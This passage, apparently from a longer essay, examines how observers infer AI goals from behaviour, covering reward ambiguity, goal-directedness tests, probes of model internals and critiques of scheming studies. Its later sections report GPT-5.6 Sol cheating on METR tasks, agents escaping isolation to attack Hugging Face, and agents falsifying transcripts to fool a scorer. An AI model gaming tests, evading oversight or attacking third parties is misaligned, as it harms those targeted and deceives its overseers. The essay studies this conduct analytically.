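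People may not have a settled view of how often goals change, either. The best-fitting probability of a change was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second task encouraged viewers to think of changing goals. They had also told these viewers that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may explain why the best-fitting planner was noisier in the second experiment. In the corridor, changing the probability of a goal change was enough to reverse the choice between attributing a goal and attributing a script.

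The model with a stop on the way would describe the corridor robot as heading for cell 2 all along, with cell 5 as a stop. The trip to cell 5 is then part of a single episode, whereas the model with changing goals divides the path into two episodes. The cells, the times and the probability of the moves are the same in both accounts. To choose between them, the observer would have to find out whether the robot already planned to return when it set out.

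### What new environments can show

Observing the system in a different environment may remove these ambiguities, most of which would remain after more observation of the same behaviour in the same environment. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a distinction, made by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh in 2016, between *representational* and *experimental* ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes no choice in any environment. The rest is experimental, and an observer can remove it by watching optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments, in which the same actions have different effects.

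We can try this on the robot that is either at the socket or away from it. Suppose an engineer installs a conveyor belt that carries the robot to the socket if it stays still, and holds it in place if it tries to drive there. The original and shaped rewards, which used to produce the same behaviour, can now produce different behaviour. A robot with the original reward, for being at the socket, will stay still. A robot with the shaped reward will drive against the belt for ever, if the reward of 9 is for *driving* whenever it is away from the socket.

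But if the reward of 9 is for *arriving*, by whatever means, the robot will also stay still and let the belt carry it. Shaping of this kind leaves the best policy the same in every environment, so an observer can't detect the shaping by adding a conveyor. How much the observer can learn about the reward from an experiment therefore depends on whether they allow rewards to depend on an action's result or only on the state and the action.

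Other agents can play the part of the conveyor. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider groups in which each agent cares about its own reward and, to some degree, about everyone else's. In a group of *n*, agent *i* acts on

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' own rewards)

where rᵢ is its own reward and λᵢ is its altruism, which is positive for a helpful agent, zero for a selfish one and negative for a hostile one. If one cook hands another an onion, she may want the soup herself or want her colleague to have it. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching one group leaves each agent's own reward uncertain up to potential shaping, even if the observer knows how altruistic everyone is.

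An observer who sees each agent in two different groups can recover the agents' rewards up to a constant, provided that changing groups alters the effects of their actions in sufficiently different ways. The proof assumes that each agent responds almost optimally to the others, with a known amount of randomness, and that its reward depends only on the situation and its own action. This last condition excludes rewards for arriving in a particular situation.

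In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) let the observer choose what the other agent responds to. Their main application is a ranger trying to learn what a poacher wants. In an invented example with two sites, the ranger guards each on half the days, chosen at random, and the western site is worth nothing to anyone. One poacher gains 2 from the eastern site whether or not the ranger is there. Another gains 6 if it is unguarded and loses 2 if it is guarded. Both expect to gain 2 on average. If each chooses a site with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected gain, both go east on 88 per cent of days, so the ranger could not tell them apart even with years of records.

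If the ranger guards the eastern site every day, the poacher who doesn't mind her will still go there on 88 per cent of days, while the other will go on only 12 per cent. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data from one fixed pair of strategies is enough for a good decision. They also give a method that chooses informative strategies as it goes. The ranger's loss from not knowing the poacher's reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after *K* encounters, so halving it takes about four times as many encounters. The method doesn't need to recover the whole reward, since some differences between rewards would never affect what the ranger should do, but it does need a list of the features that might matter to the poacher.

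None of these experiments answers Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because they all assume a planner. A robot that wants a flat battery but always does what is worst for that goal will go to the socket in every new corridor, just like a rational robot that wants a charged battery.

### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Even an observer who knows the goal may be unable to predict what a system will do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make three assumptions that favour the observer:

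- The system chooses whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world.
- In the environment where the observer has watched it, its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct.
- The observer can see the utility that each decision produces.

The observer can therefore see the system's goal, but not the rest of its model, including its beliefs about conditions it has not yet met. Bellot and colleagues ask when the observer can rule out a decision by the system after someone fixes a variable in the environment.

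Their first theorem gives the exact condition for excluding a decision. The observer's data directly cover only the cases in which the variable already had its new value. In the other cases, the system may believe almost anything about what the change would do. The observer can therefore exclude a decision only if some alternative would still be better when, for those other cases, she assumes the worst about the alternative and the best about the decision.

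In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. It is about to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the existing data, 40 per cent of patients have that blood pressure without the drug. Of these patients, all do well on treatment 1 and half do well on treatment 0. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would do at that blood pressure.

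| Treatment | Lowest expected utility the AI might believe | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The AI might therefore believe that treatment 1 is worse than treatment 0 by as much as 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, or that treatment 0 is worse than treatment 1 by as much as 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues express these as lower bounds of −0.4 on treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0, and −0.8 on treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1. The observer could exclude a treatment only if the other's lower bound were above zero. Neither bound is, so she cannot exclude either treatment, even though she knows exactly what the AI is trying to achieve. The data favour treatment 1 a little. If the same pattern held and more than two thirds of the patients already had the new blood pressure, she could exclude treatment 0.

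Data from more environments can narrow the bounds. For example, if the new conditions change both blood pressure and diet, it can help to have already watched the AI treat people whose diet alone had changed. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not what, no behaviour in the old environment rules out any decision in the new one. They also show that behaviour can never rule out that an AI considers its decisions fair, meaning that it thinks a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

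The bounds become even weaker if the goal is also hidden. An AI trained to improve a medical test result may instead pursue something that is only correlated with it. Suppose that when the test shows a good result, the patient is also healthy by the AI's own measure at least 90 per cent of the time. The lower bounds then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer can assume nothing about how the two measures are related, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and she can learn nothing from the AI's past decisions about which treatment it will choose.

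## What has been learned by attributing goals to AI agents from their behaviour?

In Bellot and colleagues' medical example, the observer already knows that each of the AI system's decisions is either treatment 0 or treatment 1. People who observe AI agents often start with similar knowledge. An AI agent is usually a language model inside a program that carries out the model's requests, such as opening a file or running a command, and returns the results. The program records each request in a log, which might read "open file, edit file, run tests", so observers don't have to work out these actions from the electrical activity in a data centre.

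### What the log leaves open

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The surrounding program treats certain stretches of this text as *tool calls*, which are requests to do something, and the rest has no direct effect. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a faulty program, and the agent writes 900 tokens that contain six calls. The user may see the whole run as one act, the repair. An observer can divide the run into consecutive stretches in 2⁵ = 32 ways if she cuts only between calls, and in 2⁸⁹⁹ ways if she may cut between any two tokens.

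The interface's designer therefore determines much of how the agent's behaviour is divided into acts by choosing the units. Another designer might have made "repair program" a single call, or every keystroke a separate one.

The names of the calls also leave out most of what an observer wants to know. Suppose an agent uses a call named "edit file" to delete a test that the program was failing. The agent has edited a file, removed a test, made the test suite pass and hidden a fault from the user. The log contains only the first of these descriptions, much as a log of Anscombe's man at the pump might read "moved handle". The observer still has to decide which effects to include in describing what the agent did, and whether it deleted the test to deceive someone or because it took the test to be wrong.

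### Using a capability

An agent that fails at a task may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be trying and lack the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by measuring how far a model uses the capabilities it has. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

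where each result is an average over many runs. A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if its abilities are poor, and one that acts at random scores 0.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each one any number of times. Each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent, so a careful agent would measure every block several times. The researchers separately test how well a model can measure by having it estimate the height of a single block. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem highest.

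With five blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 centimetres, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5. If a model measures well enough to average 17 but its towers average only 16, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

Other tasks required models to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build such towers while excerpts from Wikipedia and random changes to their actions disrupted the work. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their capabilities, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.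 Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, though the method still applies.

In the tests by Everitt and colleagues, the researchers supply the goal, so the tests do not discover one. A model that stops measuring early may give little weight to the tower's height, or it may also be trying to finish quickly. Combining several skills might itself be a skill that the separate tests miss. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that they measure something stable about each model but does not show which explanation is right.

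Persistence is no easier to interpret. Everitt and colleagues also counted how many measurements a model took when its only task was to estimate a block's height, since a persistent agent would take more. They point out that language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. A model that measured a block forty times might therefore be very careful, or it might be stuck repeating itself.

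### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave one model a simple goal and varied the conditions. They chose GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model small enough for them to study its internal states too. The model received a text map of a square grid, with symbols for the walls, its own position and the goal, and was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step it reasoned in writing and then answered "up", "down", "left" or "right".

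The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each grid. They stopped a run once it had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. The model saw the whole grid in these runs. When the researchers hid parts of the grid in other runs, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and known dead ends, and even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps needlessly. With parts of the grid hidden, they could not have told whether an agent was bad at exploring or was not pursuing the goal.

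On open floors, every move was on a shortest route to the goal, but in the densest mazes only about two thirds were. We would expect this share to fall on harder grids if the agent had a goal and limited ability.

Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed their rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal, none of which should make the task harder. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, no change made a statistically significant difference to how well the model did. They conclude that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

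The test may not support this much. Suppose the model tends to drift to the right. Reflecting a grid will help it if the goal was on the left and hurt it if the goal was on the right. If both kinds of grid are equally common, these effects cancel out, so a test for an overall difference will miss the drift. The researchers could look for the drift by sorting the pairs by the direction of the goal, or by checking whether runs on a grid and its reflection differ more than two sets of runs on the same grid.

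In the next experiments, some grids contained a key, and some of these also had a locked door. The model had no "pick up" action. It collected the key automatically by moving onto the key's square, just as the corridor robot worked the lamp by rolling over the floor plate.

| | Key opens a door on the way | Key with no door | Key on one of two equally short routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% |
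| Runs that picked up the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% |
| Moves on a shortest route | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% |

When a door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. Arghal and colleagues count this as success with an instrumental goal, a goal that matters only as a means to another goal. But the model's prompt included instructions to go to the key, pick it up and then go to the door, so the model did not have to work out these steps itself.

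Even when there was no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. When the useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67.3 per cent of runs.

One could say that the model wanted the key. It picked the key up about two-thirds of the time when doing so took no extra steps, and about one time in six on the grids without a door, where it could mean a detour. Someone who weakly wanted keys and more strongly wanted to arrive quickly would behave in much the same way.

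The model might instead head for keys out of habit. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to take the shortest route did not always override this association. This habit would not depend on what the model expected to do with the keys.

The model might also have been responding to the prompt, which said that keys unlock doors and, under the word "Important", that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. If the same prompt was used for the grids without doors, the model may have gone to the key because the prompt emphasised it. That would be closer to misapplying an instruction than to having the key as a goal.

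The published figures leave it unclear how large the effect was, which we need to know before choosing between these explanations. Even without a key, a model might not split its runs evenly between two equally short routes, because it might tend to take whichever starts by going up. Arghal and colleagues ran the same grids without the key, but they do not report how often the model took the route where the key had been. If it did so in 65 per cent of those runs, the key made almost no difference.

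The paper reports that paths with and without the key shared on average only 66 per cent of their squares. But two runs without a key would also differ if the model did not always take the same route. The model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, and with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance. The 75 per cent figure for wasted moves also needs a comparison, since some wasted moves would go towards the key's square even if it were empty.

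Further runs could distinguish between the explanations. The researchers could remove the paragraph about keys from the prompt, or replace the key with a plant. They could also add a second key. The prompt states whether the model is carrying a key, so a wish to have one should disappear after the first pickup, while an attraction to the symbol on the map should remain. Another option is to place a key just behind a long wall. A model that wanted the key would have a reason to go round the wall, but one that was only drawn towards the symbol might go up to the wall and stop. Dickinson's test for a rat's lever-pressing suggests another version, in which the prompt states that this key opens nothing.

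### Reading the model's internal states

Arghal and colleagues also looked for the model's beliefs and plans in its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained a *probe*, a small separate program, to predict from the activations what was in each square of the grid. The best probe was correct about 70 per cent of the time. It tended to spread the agent and the goal over several squares, but its best guess for each was on average less than two squares from the true position.

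This gave the researchers a second map for every step, showing what the model might have believed about the grid. They calculated the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 58 per cent were correct on the decoded map. A model that is trying to reach the goal can therefore miss it because it is wrong about where things are. McGregor and Chrisley's blob went to the wrong chute for a similar reason.

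But the model's moves fit the real grid better overall. About 87 per cent of them were correct on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. We would expect the opposite if the decoded map showed what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues reply that the model may be unsure where the agent and the goal are, and that decoding a single position for each loses information. When they allowed several possible positions, the decoded maps fit the moves better than the real grid did. The idea is reasonable, but with ten candidate positions, almost any sensible move will suit one of them. A fairer test would compare the probe's candidates with the same number of randomly chosen nearby squares.

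The probe could also have found information that the model was not using. To check, the researchers copied activations into the original run from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the model's next move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers always did, but this replaced everything the model had computed about the map, which is not very different from giving it another map. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between what the probe reads and what the model does.

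The activations also contained some information about plans. Another decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 66 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42 per cent before reasoning and 25 per cent by guessing. The map was harder to decode after reasoning, which fits the idea that reasoning turns information about the surroundings into a choice of move.

None of this explains the useless key, because the probe had no category for keys. Finding that the model represents the goal's position also doesn't show that it has a desire to get there, since a model instructed to stay away from the goal would have to keep track of its position too.

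In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as an ideal for observers of AI systems. One system would take the facts about a second system's computations, perhaps with facts about that system's surroundings, and list its propositional attitudes over time, such as believing that the door is locked or wanting to reach the goal. A fuller version would also give the mechanism behind each attitude. Chalmers notes that we can identify people's attitudes only piecemeal, largely from behaviour, and he admits that thought logging is far from trivial.

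We could use a thought log to find out whether the model wanted the key if someone had first checked that the logger was reliable. Arghal and colleagues could train and check their probe because they knew what was in every square, but researchers have no comparable record of what a model wants. They could label examples by judging the model's behaviour, but any mistakes in those judgements would carry over to the logger. They could also train models to pursue particular aims and see whether the logger detected them, though they would be assuming that the training had produced those aims and not just the matching behaviour.

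### What ChatGPT wants and what Nim said

Interpretationists, like Dennett, hold roughly that a system has whatever beliefs and desires are part of the best interpretation of its behaviour, so they would not need a log of its thoughts to attribute goals to it. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this approach to chatbots in *What does ChatGPT want? An interpretationist guide* (2025), which Arghal and colleagues cite among recent work on when attributing goals to language models is justified.

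On an interpretationist view, we find out what ChatGPT wants by looking for the desires that best make sense of its conversations. If it answers questions, corrects its mistakes when someone points them out and asks for missing details, a desire to help the user would explain all three and lead us to expect more of the same. If it then refuses to explain how to make a poison, the interpreter has to add another desire or say more carefully what counts as helping. No single sentence in its output, not even "I want to help you", is enough to establish what it wants.

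Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that a model is like a printing press, whose new sentences inherit their meaning from text that people wrote. If so, a model's output "I want to help you" would not express a desire of the model's, just as a printed line of dialogue does not express a desire of the paper. They defend this idea up to a point, but argue that it has trouble with cases where models seem to refer to new things.

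The danger for an interpretationist is that people produce interpretations easily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", a system's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but they had no estimate of how often she would put two suitable signs together by chance.

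The psychologist Herbert Terrace began with similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. When he studied recordings of Nim with his trainers, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Much of the rest looked like random signing that continued until food arrived. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs about getting an orange, with almost no grammar. Nim did make signs that were connected with oranges, but his trainers had attributed more to him than was needed to explain the signs.

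Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in studies of scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and overuse of words like "want" and "know" to describe models. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a visual puzzle for it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and that the full transcript is not public. In other experiments, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and it did, but this may show only that models follow instructions.

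They also propose a useful control, which is to compare apparent self-preservation with how the model handles a harmless conflict. Suppose an experimenter tells a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on with the problems. The model may waver in the same way if it is told to recommend one dessert and given information that another is better. If it wavered at the same rate in both cases, attributing a survival goal to it would not help explain its behaviour.

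Their last argument is that the goals a model shows may belong to a character it is playing. A model can play many characters, as an actor can, and a character's crimes tell us little about the actor. An interpretationist could reply that we should attribute desires to the character in a particular conversation, not to the underlying model. That seems a fair way to explain a single run, but it doesn't help predict how the model will behave under other prompts, which is what safety researchers most want to know. However, if a model playing a thief has access to a real bank account and takes the money, the loss is the same whether the desire to steal belonged to the model or the character.

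The comparison with apes shows that many claims about AI goals went beyond the evidence, though the claims may still be true. Summerfield and colleagues say that scheming is possible and worth studying. Nim's trainers could have learned more by testing whether he used signs in new situations, much as Bennett recommends testing for an animal's goals.

### Whether a cheating run completes the task

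Even a test of ability can depend on how the tester describes what an agent did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on a set of software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

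| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The differences come from how cheating is counted, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four as intended, passes four more by cheating and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent (four out of six) if the cheating runs are excluded.

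All three calculations use the same log, but they differ in whether a run that reached a passing score by a forbidden method counts as completing the task. Under METR's usual rule it does not, just as the swing of Maher's baseball fan did not count as a hit. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observes that the resulting figure of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

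Counting cheating as failure suits someone who wants to know how much work the model will do as asked. But it probably understates what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success probably overstates it, since finding a leaked answer may take far less skill than the task was meant to require. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

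The goal of getting a passing score explains why the model looked for hidden answers. But METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so some runs may reflect a misunderstanding of what the task allowed. If a clearer prohibition stopped the cheating, it would be too strong to say that the model's goal was to pass by any means. Everitt and colleagues' formula would not settle this, because it requires a definition of success first. The same run would count as fully goal-directed if success meant a pass, but as a failure if success meant an honest solution.

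METR drew a further conclusion from how openly the model misbehaved. It found this somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents and would probably also notice worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. This is a sensible response to the problem that good behaviour can come from good aims or from successful concealment. But it also means that behaviour alone could not reassure METR, which says that it would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

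### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were among about 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked, not to steal the answers.

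The evidence included much more than a list of actions. There were about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the strings of text that were supposed to prove success. If they had only wanted answers, they could have submitted those strings and stopped.

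The agents carried on because they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents put enormous effort into getting past an obstacle that did not exist. Explaining this effort takes both the goal of passing and the false belief about the scorer. The evidence is about as strong as a single episode can provide, because the agents' messages, their reasoning and the direction of their work all agree.

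Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because it may leave out what influenced the behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues report experiments in which a hint changed a model's answer, but the model often did not mention the hint in its reasoning. In this incident, the agents' actions support their stated reasons, since they also divided up the work of studying the scorer and spent days on it. It would be odd to conclude that they were really pursuing something else.

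Even so, "the agents wanted to understand the scorer" may describe the organisers better than the rest. Of 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their tasks. They joined because they thought the group's research would be broadly useful, and because they were inclined to help their "peers". Other agents had also been sending them requests. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Summerfield and colleagues' more mundane explanation, that models tend to do what someone asks, could explain much of the participation without assuming that each agent had a strong interest in the scorer.

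Some agents ran experiments that might ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's terms, this looks like positive altruism. But the organisers looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, and in one message told an agent that it had no score to lose. If an agent believed this, it was giving up very little. To measure how much it cared about the others, an observer would have to see what it did when it still had a good chance of passing.

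How the activity ended is also ambiguous. The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, after the attack had produced nothing useful for deceiving the scorer, as we would expect if deceiving the scorer was their goal. But many agents, including the main coordinators the investigators had identified, stopped running at about the same time, for reasons the investigators do not know.

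The best test would be to run the same agents again and tell them truthfully that nobody would check how they had obtained their answers. If they then submitted the answers and left Hugging Face alone, this would strongly support the investigators' account. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test with the internal OpenAI model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut off access to it. Although their record of what the agents did was unusually detailed, they had little evidence of what the agents would have done in other circumstances.

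The account also does not settle how far the chain of reasons goes. The agents looked for clues in order to understand the scorer, and wanted to understand it in order to pass. The investigation did not cover how their behaviour arose, so it does not show whether they wanted to pass for its own sake or because training had rewarded passing and left them with a habit of pursuing it. It is also unclear whether the goal belonged to each agent, to the group, or to the model that most of them were copies of. The investigators' evidence about collective projects best fits a goal held by the group, but an observer who counts the whole group as one agent can see the messages between its members as that agent's deliberations.

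Wijk and colleagues could not read all of this material themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to search it, sort the messages into categories and pick out revealing episodes. They found that the copies' accounts were often written from the point of view of the agent being described. In one case an agent had given a malicious change an innocent label, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could, but warn that the accounts may have been too charitable or may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

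Some of the logs were also false. The agents wanted the scorer to see a respectable method, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. The investigators found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An observer who trusted the actions named in the falsified parts would misidentify what the agents did before even asking about their goals.
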